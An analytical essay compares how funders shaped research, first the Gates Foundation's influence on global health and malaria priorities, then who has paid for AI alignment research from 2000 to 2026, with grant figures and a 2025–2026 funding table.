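The researchers declared that they held major Gates grants. The grants gave them a reason to defend the foundation, but they also knew where the money went after it reached them, which outsiders could not learn from a website. They are more convincing about that than about the review process, because successful applicants cannot say how the foundation treated everyone else. Even if most of the money ended up in Africa, an institution in London or Seattle still held the contract and answered to the funder.

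The Lancet's editors drew a harsher conclusion from the audit than McCoy and colleagues had. In *What has the Gates Foundation done for global health?* (2009), they wrote that the grants "do not reflect the burden of disease endured by those in deepest poverty". They had heard from scientists that large malaria grants were distorting health programmes in places where other diseases did more harm. McCoy and colleagues noted that maternal health problems and mental illness, which account for a great deal of illness among women in poorer countries, had received less than HIV and malaria. But they thought nobody could judge the foundation's priorities in isolation, since it might be filling gaps that other funders had left.

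The foundation declined the Lancet's invitation to respond. In a statement quoted in KFF Health News' *Study Examines Gates Foundation's Influence on Global Health*, it welcomed the audit and said it used its "best judgment" about where its money could most reduce health inequity.

Matching grants to the burden of disease would be a poor rule for a research funder. If one disease does twice as much harm as another but nobody has a promising idea for treating it, doubling its budget may achieve nothing. The funder would do better to ask how much harm the next million dollars would prevent, which depends on the state of the science and on what everyone else is funding. Outsiders can't easily answer that, particularly if they don't know how the funder compares proposals, so they tend to argue about the burden of disease, which they can look up.

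### Counting lost years of healthy life

The usual measure of burden is the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY. One DALY is the loss of one year of healthy life. Christopher Murray and Alan Lopez developed the measure in the early 1990s for a study that the World Bank used, before the Gateses had begun funding global health on a large scale. It adds together two kinds of loss:

- Years of life lost = number of deaths × the years each person could still have expected to live.
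- Years lived with disability = number of cases × disability weight × average duration in years.

The disability weight runs from 0, for full health, to 1, for a state as bad as death. Researchers set the weights by asking people to compare different conditions.

In a hypothetical district, malaria kills ten three-year-olds in a year. Each could have expected to live another 85 years, so their deaths account for 850 DALYs. Another 2,000 people have malaria for two weeks, or about 0.04 years. With a disability weight of 0.05, their illness adds 2,000 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 4 DALYs. In the same year, 400 people live with depression all year, which at a weight of 0.4 adds 160 DALYs. The district therefore loses 854 DALYs to malaria and 160 to depression, which would not appear at all in a count of deaths.

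The measure includes several moral judgements. A young child's death counts for far more than an old person's, because the child loses more years. Early versions also gave less weight to years in the future and to years lived in childhood or old age. People can reject these choices and still find a single unit useful for comparing blindness, malaria and back pain.

In 2007 the foundation gave the University of Washington $105 million over ten years to create the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, with Murray as its director. The institute's work would include judging which treatments are effective and ranking countries' health systems. McNeil (2008) reported in *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized* that the WHO regarded these as its own core tasks, and that some scientists said privately that the foundation was "creating its own W.H.O." Murray, a former WHO official, replied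 that member countries put pressure on the agency and that his institute would be free of that.

Murray had a point, because countries that dislike their rankings can put pressure on the WHO. But his institute relied on the foundation, and the institute's figures might help people judge the foundation's programmes. The foundation had not entirely abandoned the WHO's statistics, since its largest grant to the agency in the audit, $50 million, supported a separate network for health data. The Lancet, otherwise critical, praised the new institute in its 2009 editorial as a "valuable independent scientific monitor".

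The WHO was already publishing its own disease burden estimates, which McCoy and colleagues used, so the foundation did not invent the norm of measuring health in DALYs. It contributed by paying for a large permanent staff outside government to produce such estimates, which made them easier for everyone else to use.

### Do such measures put health systems at a disadvantage?

Some researchers think the Gates Foundation's emphasis on measurement has drawn attention away from health systems, meaning the clinics, staff, supplies and records that a country uses to treat every disease. De Bengy Puyvallée, Storeng and Rushton (2025), in *The Gates Foundation's network diplomacy in European donor countries*, cite several studies that credit the foundation with "epistemic power", or influence over what counts as knowledge. On this view, the foundation has helped favour technological solutions and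 global metrics over the social causes of illness and locally relevant data.

In principle, DALYs count the benefits of clinics as fairly as those of bed nets, but the benefits of clinics are harder to measure. Suppose bed nets would prevent half of the malaria in a district, averting 427 DALYs a year. More nurses would avert 500, but across thirty conditions, from difficult births to pneumonia. A trial of the nets needs to track only one disease, while a study of the nurses would have to detect an average of about 17 DALYs per condition and separate them from the effects of new roads, better harvests and other changes that year. A funder that wants firm evidence for each grant will probably buy the nets, even though the nurses would do more good.

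The tables may reinforce this because they are organised by disease. When a clinic has no working refrigerator, the effects appear under measles, tetanus and a dozen other headings, and each heading can look like a reason for a programme against that disease alone.

People have made this complaint about CHAMPS, a network the foundation funds to improve the data itself. CHAMPS takes small tissue samples from children who have died to find out what killed them. *Navigating uncertainties of death* (2023) draws on interviews with people in global health about the method. Many applauded the foundation for funding something that other funders would not. Others said it was mainly interested in high-profile projects rather than low-key investment in health systems.

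Blaming the metrics is hard to justify, though. If DALYs had determined the foundation's spending, it would have spent much more on heart disease, cancer and depression, which cause a large share of the world's lost healthy years. But less than 3% of its disbursements went to chronic non-communicable diseases, according to *Global Health Philanthropy and Institutional Relationships* (2011). Its critics used burden estimates to argue that it was neglecting these diseases.

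The founders' own preferences explain the pattern better than measurement does. In his annual letter for 2009, which McCoy and colleagues quote, Gates called optimism about technology "a fundamental part of the foundation's approach". He expected a handful of new vaccines to account for much of the reduction in children's deaths. Someone with that belief would have favoured vaccines over clinics even without the DALY. Measurement probably mattered more for choosing between technologies and for persuading other donors that a programme worked.

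Defenders of the foundation's approach can also argue that governments are responsible for providing clinics. McCoy and colleagues mention this argument and found that 42% of the money had gone on delivering care or on buying and supplying existing drugs, vaccines and equipment. But disease-specific programmes delivered most of this care, and they feared that such programmes could undermine a country's wider health system.

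### From controlling malaria to eradicating it

Malaria research is the clearest example of how the foundation changed a goal. Public health specialists distinguish between three aims. Control means reducing a disease to a locally acceptable level. Elimination means ending its transmission within a region. Both require continued effort to stop the disease from returning. Eradication means ending the disease permanently worldwide, after which no further effort is needed.

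The WHO ran a global malaria eradication campaign from 1955 to 1969. It relied mainly on spraying houses with insecticide, which did little against mosquitoes that feed outdoors, and it neglected research. After the campaign failed, most experts avoided talking about eradication. According to *MALVAC 2012 scientific forum*, more than 200 scientists contributed in 2006 to a plan for malaria vaccines, whose main goal was a vaccine that would prevent over 80% of clinical disease for more than four years. The plan focused on children under five and on *Plasmodium falciparum*, the deadliest of the malaria parasites.

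On 17 October 2007 the Gateses told about 300 researchers, funders and officials in Seattle that the world should again aim to eradicate malaria. Melinda Gates said, "any goal short of eradicating malaria is accepting malaria". In *Gates Foundation shapes investments to 'accelerate to zero' on malaria*, Cheney (2016) credits her words with helping to start a wider shift. The WHO and other organisations soon voiced support.

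Eradicating malaria requires different tools from controlling it. Malaria dies out in an area only if each case leads to fewer than one new case on average, as when 100 cases lead to 80, and those to 64. A drug that cures a sick child may do little to lower that average, because people without symptoms can also carry the parasite and infect mosquitoes.

More than 250 scientists took part in 20 meetings to work out what research the new goal of eradicating malaria required. They published the results in January 2011, with *A Research Agenda to Underpin Malaria Eradication* (Alonso, Brown and colleagues, 2011) as the introduction. The scientists did not believe that existing tools could eradicate malaria. They asked for a drug that would clear every parasite from the body in a single visit, including the dormant liver forms of *Plasmodium vivax*, and then protect the person for at least a month.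 It would have to be safe enough to give to healthy people. They also wanted insecticides that work in new ways, methods for controlling mosquitoes that bite outdoors, and tests that could detect very low levels of transmission.

The change was greatest for vaccines. A few researchers had been working on transmission-blocking vaccines, which stop a person from passing malaria on. In an infected person's blood, some of the parasites turn into male and female forms, which a mosquito swallows when it bites. They fuse in its gut and multiply, and the mosquito can then infect somebody else. The vaccine makes people produce antibodies that the mosquito swallows along with the parasites, and these stop the parasites from developing. The vaccinated person can still fall ill, and benefits only later, when fewer mosquitoes nearby carry malaria.

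The malaria researcher Carole Long told The Pharmaceutical Journal that before the Seattle meeting, it "wasn't clear that the field was particularly supportive" of this idea. Robert Sauerwein, who was developing such a vaccine, said the Gateses' announcement had "totally changed the whole field" and made the idea mainstream. In 2014 the foundation gave PATH's malaria vaccine programme $156 million. BioSpace reported that the programme was pursuing both vaccines to stop people from catching malaria and vaccines to stop mosquitoes from catching it from people.

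The new goal also affected what counted as evidence. Researchers normally test a vaccine by comparing how many vaccinated and unvaccinated people fall ill. That comparison doesn't work if the vaccine doesn't protect the person who takes it. Ashley Birkett, who ran PATH's programme, thought a proper trial would probably need more than 50 separate communities, with little movement of people or mosquitoes between them. Researchers instead mixed volunteers' blood serum with parasites, fed the mixture to mosquitoes and counted the parasites that developed. In one early study, three doses gave only a few of 30 volunteers enough antibodies to cut the parasites by more than half. Eleven volunteers then took a fourth dose, and nine of them had enough.

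By 2013 the official plan had changed as well. *Malaria Policy Advisory Committee to the WHO* (2013) reported that the revised version covered both *falciparum* and *vivax*, and had reducing transmission as a second goal alongside preventing illness. In an article carried by Lincoln Daily News in 2016, David Brandling-Bennett, a malaria adviser at the foundation, said the foundation had moved from thinking that "any drug or vaccine is good" to asking what would be a "game changer".

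It is less clear how far scientists changed their work. World spending on malaria research rose from $131 million in 1993 to $610 million in 2011, but that period includes the years before Seattle, and the totals do not separate transmission research from the rest. Sauerwein stood to gain from the new interest. The 2011 agenda also made it easy to relabel existing work. The vaccine group proposed replacing the term "transmission-blocking vaccines" with the broader "vaccines that interrupt malaria transmission". *A Research Agenda for Malaria Eradication* explains that some vaccines scientists were already developing against illness might also reduce transmission if they worked well enough, so these could come under the new name.

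The older goal produced the first widely used malaria vaccine, RTS,S, which protects young children against illness. The foundation gave PATH $108 million in 2005 to test it. In a large pilot in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi that began in 2019, RTS,S reduced severe malaria by about 30%, according to *Identification of Novel Malaria Transmission-Blocking Vaccine Candidates*. PATH's research director had said years earlier that the vaccine would probably save many lives but was too weak to help eliminate the disease. If the foundation had adopted its "game changer" test a few years sooner, it might have been less willing to pay for RTS,S.

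The Gateses set the goal of eradicating malaria, and specialists wrote the research agenda for reaching it. But the two groups were not entirely separate. KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation's Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting* describes the scientists who wrote the agenda as funded by the foundation. Regina Rabinovich, the foundation's malaria chief in 2008, was later the first author of an update, Rabinovich, Drakeley and colleagues (2017), in *malERA*. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Elimination of Malaria May Not Be Feasible, Experts Warn* (2008) noted that hardly any experts expected malaria to disappear within a few decades when the Gateses set the goal. Specialists would probably have chosen a more cautious goal themselves.

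### The "cartel" memo

Arata Kochi, the WHO's malaria chief, was one of the doubters and would rather have spent the money on bed nets. Around the time of the Seattle meeting, he sent his director general a memo about the foundation's growing dominance of malaria research. The New York Times obtained the memo and published McNeil's story about it in February 2008.

Kochi accepted that the foundation's money was crucial, but wrote that many leading malaria scientists were now "locked up in a 'cartel'". He said their funding was linked, so each had an interest in protecting the others' work, and independent reviewers were becoming hard to find. He called the foundation's decision-making "a closed internal process", accountable only to itself.

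His example was IPTi, a treatment in which babies receive an old malaria drug at their routine vaccinations. Early studies found that it cut malaria cases by about 25%. But each dose protected a baby for only a month, the drug could occasionally cause fatal reactions, and resistance to it was spreading. When WHO scientists raised doubts, Kochi wrote, they met "intense and aggressive opposition" from the foundation and the scientists it funded.

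Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health programme, denied that it held scientists captive or second-guessed them. "We encourage a lot of external review," he said. The WHO distanced itself from the memo, describing it as one department's view. Amir Attaran, a health policy expert at the University of Ottawa, thought Kochi was "dead right" and described "stomach-churning group think" among policy groups the foundation funded.

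Both sides had interests to protect. Kochi's agency was losing influence to the foundation, and he had already lost his job running the WHO's tuberculosis work, partly because he offended donors. Yamada was defending his own programme. Grantees' opinions are hard to use as evidence because so many people depend on the foundation and are reluctant to criticise it, which the political scientist Jeremy Youde calls the "Bill Chill". Undark's *The Gates Foundation's Global Reach Expands, to Mixed Reviews* (2025) reports that every university featured in the article had received at least one Gates grant.

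Records could settle more of the dispute than testimony can. If Kochi was right about reviewers, Gates-funded scientists would score one another's proposals more generously than outsiders would. The foundation could have tested this by assigning reviewers at random, as Boudreau and colleagues later did at an American medical school. Specialists in that study scored proposals close to their own field more harshly, which is mild evidence against Kochi's claim, but they did not share grants with the applicants.

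His worry about diversity needs a different test, which could compare the range of methods and conclusions in malaria papers before and after 2000 with the range for a disease that attracted less Gates money. In the late 1990s the world spent as little as $84 million a year on malaria research, and drug companies had largely left the field. The foundation then put in about $1.2 billion over some eight years. A field can become more varied as it grows, even while one funder comes to dominate it, but researchers whose ideas that funder dislikes may still have no other source of money.

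The WHO recommended IPTi in 2010 for parts of Africa where malaria was common and resistance to the drug was low. The scientists the foundation backed therefore had a reasonable case, but the limits on the recommendation show that Kochi's colleagues had one too. Only the WHO's internal records could show whether it was swayed by evidence or by pressure.

### Vaccines and treatments

The foundation's critics generally accept that its money has helped save many lives. The Lancet's editors called GAVI the foundation's most important contribution to global health, and credited the foundation's advocacy with making the US National Institutes of Health take diseases of poor countries more seriously. The foundation was also an early supporter of the Global Fund, which pays for treatment and prevention of AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. The Gates Foundation's *The Global Fund works* (2025) reports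 that the fund has helped save an estimated 70 million lives since 2002.

That estimate comes from a donor with an interest in the fund's reputation, and governments have provided most of the fund's money. Deaths among young children halved in the first two decades of this century, but the foundation should not get credit for the whole decline, because economic growth and governments' own health programmes also contributed.

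The case that a funder paid for work that would not otherwise have happened is stronger for neglected diseases than for most examples from other fields. A Sloan grant to an economist or a Rockefeller grant to a chemist often went to someone who already had other support. Companies had little reason to develop a malaria vaccine for families who could not pay for it, and the field's total budget was tiny before the Gates Foundation arrived. The American government also helped fund some of the foundation's projects, such as the early trials of transmission-blocking vaccines, but it is hard to see who else would have provided hundreds of millions of dollars for malaria in the 2000s.

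### Conditional money for the WHO

The foundation has become one of the WHO's largest donors. *Who's leading WHO?*, a study summarised by BMJ Group in October 2025, examined the 640 grants, worth $5.5 billion, that the foundation made to the agency between 2000 and 2024. Almost 60% of the money was for polio, and more than half was for vaccine programmes and related projects (the two categories overlap). Strengthening health systems received $37.4 million, or 0.7%, and water and sanitation received 0.2%. Less than 1% went to non-communicable diseases, which cause 74% of deaths worldwide.

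These proportions differ greatly from the WHO's own strategy. The agency could not have spent a polio grant on health systems, so the foundation did not simply take money away from them. Any harm is indirect. Staff follow the available money, and an agency with a well-funded polio department and a poorly funded health systems department will have more expertise in polio than in health systems.

The study puts much of the blame on governments, which have failed for four decades to raise their compulsory contributions in line with the WHO's needs. About nine-tenths of the WHO's income is now voluntary, and donors attach conditions to almost all of it. Governments attach conditions too, so the WHO would have had this problem without the Gates Foundation, though it might have had less money and given other diseases more attention.

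### Influence over other donors

The foundation also tries to influence how governments spend their aid. De Bengy Puyvallée and colleagues traced this work in Britain, Germany and France using meeting records, partnership agreements and the foundation's grants database. The foundation opened an office in London in 2010 and one in Berlin in 2018, and has representatives in Paris, Brussels and Stockholm. In 2023 it spent $328 million worldwide on policy and advocacy grants. The researchers count more than $3.5 billion in grants to British organisations since 1997, $627 million to French ones and $577 million to German ones. Imperial College London alone received $338 million.

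They call this "network diplomacy". The foundation pays for research, think tanks and campaign groups in a country, meets its ministers regularly, and then invests alongside its government in programmes such as GAVI. They argue that as the network grows, the foundation's preferred policy starts to look like a consensus and the alternatives go unnoticed. This resembles Kochi's complaint about scientists, on a larger scale.

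The study documents the foundation's contacts very well but gives weaker evidence of their effect. European governments kept funding GAVI and the Global Fund, as the foundation wanted, but they might have done so anyway, since several of them helped to found GAVI and vaccines are popular with voters. By mid-2025, Britain and France had cut their overall aid budgets, despite the foundation's fifteen years of building relationships there.

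### American withdrawal and the end date of 2045

In January 2025 the United States, then the WHO's largest funder, announced that it would leave in January 2026. The Trump administration also dismantled the government's main aid agency and made deep cuts to its HIV programme. Undark put the resulting gap in global health funding at $10 billion or more and reported that the foundation had become the WHO's largest funder for the first time.

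The foundation's influence therefore grew partly because the United States withdrew funding. The foundation cannot replace that money, as both its staff and outside experts told Undark. Salim Abdool Karim, who directs an AIDS research centre in South Africa and advises the foundation, said that Gates money had only supplemented what American agencies provided for research there. The foundation also might not pay for the same things. The WHO can spend membership fees on whatever its governing bodies choose, but it can't use a polio grant to cover a shortfall elsewhere.

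In May 2025 Gates announced that the foundation would spend about $200 billion over twenty years and then close. The Gates Foundation's *The road to 2045* (2026), a letter from its chief executive, Mark Suzman, gives 31 December 2045 as the latest date for closing. At least 70% of the money will go towards ending preventable deaths of mothers and children and controlling infectious diseases. "We're actively narrowing our priorities," Suzman said in an interview carried by Fortune (2026). The budget for 2026 is a record $9 billion, but the foundation plans to cut up to 500 of its 2,375 posts by 2030, Fortune reported in January.

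According to the letter, the world can eradicate both polio and malaria by 2045. But malaria illness and deaths, which fell considerably between 2000 and 2015, then stopped falling, and Suzman writes that deaths from HIV, tuberculosis and malaria rose in 2025. He thinks child deaths almost certainly rose that year too, for the first time this century. The medical anthropologist Marlee Tichenor doubts that eradicating polio or malaria is realistic. Global health organisations once hoped to eradicate polio by 2000, but it remains endemic in Afghanistan and Pakistan. She argues that chasing the last cases can draw resources away from the places that most need them.

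Researchers have two decades to prepare for the foundation's closure, about twice as long as Sloan gave its marine biologists. Eradicating malaria suits a funder with an end date because success would leave nothing more to pay for, although the Gateses adopted that goal in 2007, long before they set the date. Controlling the disease has no end point, so if malaria is still killing people in 2046, countries will need someone else to pay for nets and drugs, and for new insecticides as mosquitoes become resistant to the old ones.

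## Who has paid for AI alignment research, 2000–2026

AI alignment research, unlike global health, had no established specialists or official bodies when its first donors arrived. A few wealthy individuals paid for most of it until about 2015, and Coefficient Giving then became its main charitable funder. Governments, AI companies and general science foundations have joined since 2023, but in 2026 most of the charitable money still comes from donors who were already worried about advanced AI.

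### A handful of donors, 2000–2014

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, internet entrepreneurs who paid its early costs. The institute first aimed to speed up the arrival of advanced AI, but within a few years Yudkowsky decided that making such a system safe was more urgent. The investor Peter Thiel began giving in 2006, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers behind Skype, followed a few years later. In 2013 the institute changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

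These donors mostly supported the organisation as a whole, so its staff chose the problems. The donors already accepted the institute's central worry, so they did not need outside reviewers or yearly measurements. A gift from the technology author James Martin helped the philosopher Nick Bostrom open the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, which gave the subject a base at a university.

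Records of this period are sparse. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) describes Trace, a database of $3.5 billion in AI safety funding whose earliest dated grant is from 2007. Manifund, an online platform where donors fund projects in public, keeps the fullest current list of the field's funders.

### Larger donors and a collapse, 2015–2022

In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit that Tallinn had co-founded. Musk was a committed donor, but the institute awarded the money much as the NIH awards grants, through an open competition in which outside experts reviewed the proposals. That summer it gave about $7 million to 37 projects, many of them at universities.

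Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, added about $1.2 million to the competition. Open Philanthropy had grown out of a partnership between GiveWell, which looks for charities backed by strong evidence, and Good Ventures, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's foundation. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, had published a long criticism of the Singularity Institute in 2012 and declined to recommend it to donors. Over the next few years he came to see advanced AI as one of the most important risks a philanthropist could work on. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined its board.

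Smaller funds helped people whom large foundations tended to miss. The Long-Term Future Fund, which opened in 2017, made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million before it closed in August 2026. The average grant was about $42,000, enough to support one researcher for several months. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund followed in 2019.

For a few months in 2022, the field seemed to have a second donor on Open Philanthropy's scale. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund with colleagues that February. The fund planned to give at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, for work on AI, engineered pandemics and other threats to humanity's long-term future. In November, FTX's customers rushed to withdraw deposits that the company did not have. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund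 would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023.

Some grantees had hired people or turned down other offers because of the fund's promises, and FTX's administrators also tried to recover gifts the fund had already paid. Bankman-Fried had said he shared the field's aims, which shows that a donor's agreement with a field's founders does not guarantee that the money will last.

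### Government programmes and the Alignment Project

In 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the generalist funder that led the nanotechnology initiative, opened a $20 million programme on the safety of machine learning systems. Open Philanthropy, a donor committed to the field, supplied part of the money. The NSF set out the topic in its call for proposals and used its usual panels of outside researchers to judge the applications.

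The NSF and DARPA, the US military's research agency, jointly run a newer programme called AI Forge, with help from the government's AI standards centre. According to Manifund, it pays for research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control, robustness and assurance. Awards are about $1.5 million for one year, and only American universities may apply.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, launched the Alignment Project in 2025. The institute's *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged roughly £450,000. The backers include governments in Britain, Canada and Australia, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Schmidt Sciences and some donors who were already committed to AI safety.

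The institute created the fund and has an expert advisory board for it. Its own alignment researchers can help grantees shape their projects and discuss ideas with them. Some grantees also receive computing power. The institute is therefore more involved than a funder that only provides money and receives reports, as Warren Weaver was at the Rockefeller Foundation. The institute thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, but it expected to make other academic grants.

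OpenAI gave the fund $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the money does not create a new selection process "nor influence the existing process", but allows the fund to support more projects that experts had already vetted.

The statement is believable for that round because the institute had already gathered a large pool of proposals and had experts review them, so extra money would mostly have funded proposals further down an existing list. It is less reassuring about later rounds. The institute may want OpenAI to give again, and researchers who know that AI companies are paying may choose their proposals accordingly. Outsiders also cannot check much, because Manifund found no published figures for what each coalition member paid.

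OpenAI justifies paying outside researchers by arguing that AI companies are best placed to do research that needs their newest models and a lot of computing power, while independent researchers can explore conceptual ideas that might matter if today's main methods fail. A company with this view might deliberately pay outsiders for work it would not fund internally.

Canada's part of the Alignment Project went through CIFAR, a research organisation funded mostly by governments and foundations. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four Canadian projects that draw on game theory, statistics and physics. Each receives $165,000 for one year and may get a second. Three of the four leaders already held AI chairs funded by CIFAR. The fourth, Yonatan Kahn, will use simulated data from high-energy physics to test theories of how AI systems learn. Research like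 this could bring a new method into alignment, or it might have gone ahead anyway under another name. A short project summary is not enough to tell which.

### Schmidt Sciences and the OpenAI Foundation

Schmidt Sciences, funded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, fits the definition of a generalist most easily. It supports several areas of science, mainly in universities, and its wider AI programme focuses more on making AI useful and speeding up its development than on safety. In February 2025 it chose 27 AI safety projects to share about $10 million, or roughly $370,000 each on average. In early 2026 it added 21 projects on AI systems that do extra computation while answering, but did not publish their total funding.

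Staff at Schmidt Sciences choose the topics it funds, and it accepts applications only in response to its calls for proposals. In 2026 it held calls on trustworthy AI, interpretability and the safety of many interacting AI systems. Google DeepMind, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and others joined the third call, which offered a total of up to $10 million. Awards were worth up to $1 million over one or two years. According to Manifund, Schmidt had not announced winners for any of the three calls by 1 November, although decisions on two had been due in the summer.

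People who already knew the field helped Schmidt enter it. Its five-member advisory board includes JueYan Zhang, who runs a committed fund called the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), and Ajeya Cotra, who spent years at Open Philanthropy. Michael Belinsky, who led the safety programme, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. A generalist's money can therefore go to projects that specialists would have picked anyway, at least while the generalist relies on their advice.

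The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the foundation's "AI resilience" programme, which covers biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. The foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* forecasts more than $1 billion of spending across several programmes over the next year, and $25 billion on AI resilience and the life sciences in the years after that.

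Very little is public about how it chooses grants. In June 2026 it was finalising more than $130 million for AI resilience, but as of 1 November it had not published a list of recipients. It had named only three people on the team and offered no way to apply for AI safety money. It was still looking for a programme officer for AI model safety, so the person who will shape its alignment grants may not have started work.

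Companies have also pooled money before. In 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, set up a safety fund of just over $10 million. According to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two general foundations, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The Meridian Institute, an independent organisation, managed the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The forum then took over the fund and planned to spend what remained on narrowly defined research into urgent bottlenecks.

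### How the committed donors choose

Unlike these newcomers, Coefficient Giving usually looks for grantees itself instead of waiting for applications, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. It approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who wants to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after first speaking with him.

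Coefficient's largest grants are much bigger than anything Schmidt or the Alignment Project offers. In 2026 it approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. Its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that might work against their users, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Schmidt and the Alignment Project mostly fund projects inside universities that will survive without them. Coefficient funds whole organisations, which might have to close if it stopped funding them.

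Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund tries to spread judgement among several people. Its recommenders estimate how much good each extra sum would do for each applicant, and software uses these estimates to simulate how they would divide the budget. If a recommender thinks a group could use its first $100,000 very well but the next $100,000 only moderately well, the software may allocate the second sum to another group. The funders then decide how closely to follow the results. In 2026, twelve part-time recommenders took part, and the main round made 115 grants totalling $63 million, more than twice the fund's highest estimate. Tallinn provided $34 million and Moskovitz $29 million.

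In September the head of the company that runs the process admitted that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that some applications evaluators had recommended did not go forward. Lightcone Commons, which started in 2026, uses a simplified version of the process and hopes to hold a round every month.

Other funds compete on speed. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, made nearly 1,250 small grants in the first ten months of 2026 and takes five days on average to decide on the smallest ones. The German investor Jan Beckers launched the GTR fund in September with €50 million over three to seven years, and it promises applicants a first response within 21 days. By contrast, academics who applied to Schmidt in May were still waiting in November.

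### The test for 2025 and 2026

The figures below are from Manifund's bulletin of 1 November 2026, and many are estimates. The last column labels funders as committed donors or generalists, except for the OpenAI Foundation, which has its own label because it is hard to classify.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Expected 2026, $ million | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Committed |
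| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Disputed |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Committed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Committed |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | Committed |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Committed |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Committed |
| AISTOF | 15 | 40 | Committed |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Generalist |
| BlueDot Impact | about 0 | 11 | Committed |
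| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 | Committed |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Committed |
| Transformative AI Fund and its predecessor | 1.2 | 4 | Committed |
| Total | about 566 | about 1,852 | |

In 2025 Schmidt was the only generalist funder with an entry, and it gave less than 2% of the total. Schmidt and the OpenAI Foundation together should give $270 million in 2026, about 15% of the total. If the foundation doesn't count as a generalist, the generalist share is about 1%.

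The expected total more than triples in a year, with Coefficient accounting for almost half of the increase and the OpenAI Foundation for about a fifth. Several funders on the list are new but get their money from existing donors. Lightcone's first round, for example, draws on Tallinn and Moskovitz, and much of BlueDot's money comes from Coefficient. Most of the growth so far comes from established donors giving much more.

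These totals are rough. Some money is counted twice, as when Coefficient funds BlueDot and BlueDot makes grants of its own. Longview mainly advises other donors, and its $200 million was a target on a page it later removed. Astralis and Coefficient both fund policy work as well as research. Macroscopic's $100 million covers all its causes, including animal welfare. Coefficient's 2025 entry combines two of its funds, one of which is not only for AI, and is $58 million more than its own count of technical safety, security and field-building grants. Its public grants list also omits some large awards, such as the one to Resolution.

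The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is the figure that matters most for the test, but it is one of the least reliable. It is an estimate based on what the foundation had said it was preparing, and it covers pandemics, cybersecurity and young people as well as model safety. If the foundation divided the money equally among these four areas, about $62 million would go to model safety, and the generalist share would fall from 15% to about 5%.

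The table also leaves out governments and companies. The Alignment Project's fund was about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used. Counting all of it as generalist money would raise the generalists' share only to about 16%, and some of it came from committed donors. In October 2026, Nvidia promised British researchers computing power for work on the safety and security of AI agents, which it valued at $250 million over five years. That would add about $50 million a year, but researchers cannot pay salaries with it.

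Spending inside AI companies is a much larger gap in the table. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ many alignment researchers and give them expensive computing power, but they don't publish comparable totals. If the table included this spending, companies might be the field's main funders. It is hard to call them generalists, since they pay for alignment research partly because they need it to sell their products.

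Several generalist funders now run alignment programmes, and university researchers can apply to some of them. These funders still supply well under half of the field's charitable money. In malaria research after 1999, by contrast, a single newcomer's grants were larger than all the funding that had come before.

### Hard cases

Counting Coefficient as a generalist would reverse this result. It does not obviously favour AI over its other causes. Reid (2026) announced on 30 November, in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, that Coefficient's commitments to the health charities GiveWell recommends would reach $4.5 billion over three years. Those charities and AI safety should each receive about $1 billion in 2026. On this view, generalists arrived when Karnofsky changed his mind, provided 74% of the table's money in 2025, and will provide 69%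 in 2026.

Coefficient supports many causes, but its AI staff share the field's central concern, which makes it a committed donor rather than a generalist. Its officers still compare grants and reject good proposals, so grantees face some of the pressure to show results that they would face from a generalist.

The OpenAI Foundation is harder to classify. Like a generalist funder, it supports medical research and community groups as well as AI safety. But its mission, which comes from OpenAI's founders, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) benefits everyone. It also owns part of OpenAI, whose products its grantees may need to criticise. That stake is the foundation's main asset, and a study showing that OpenAI's models are dangerous could lower its value.

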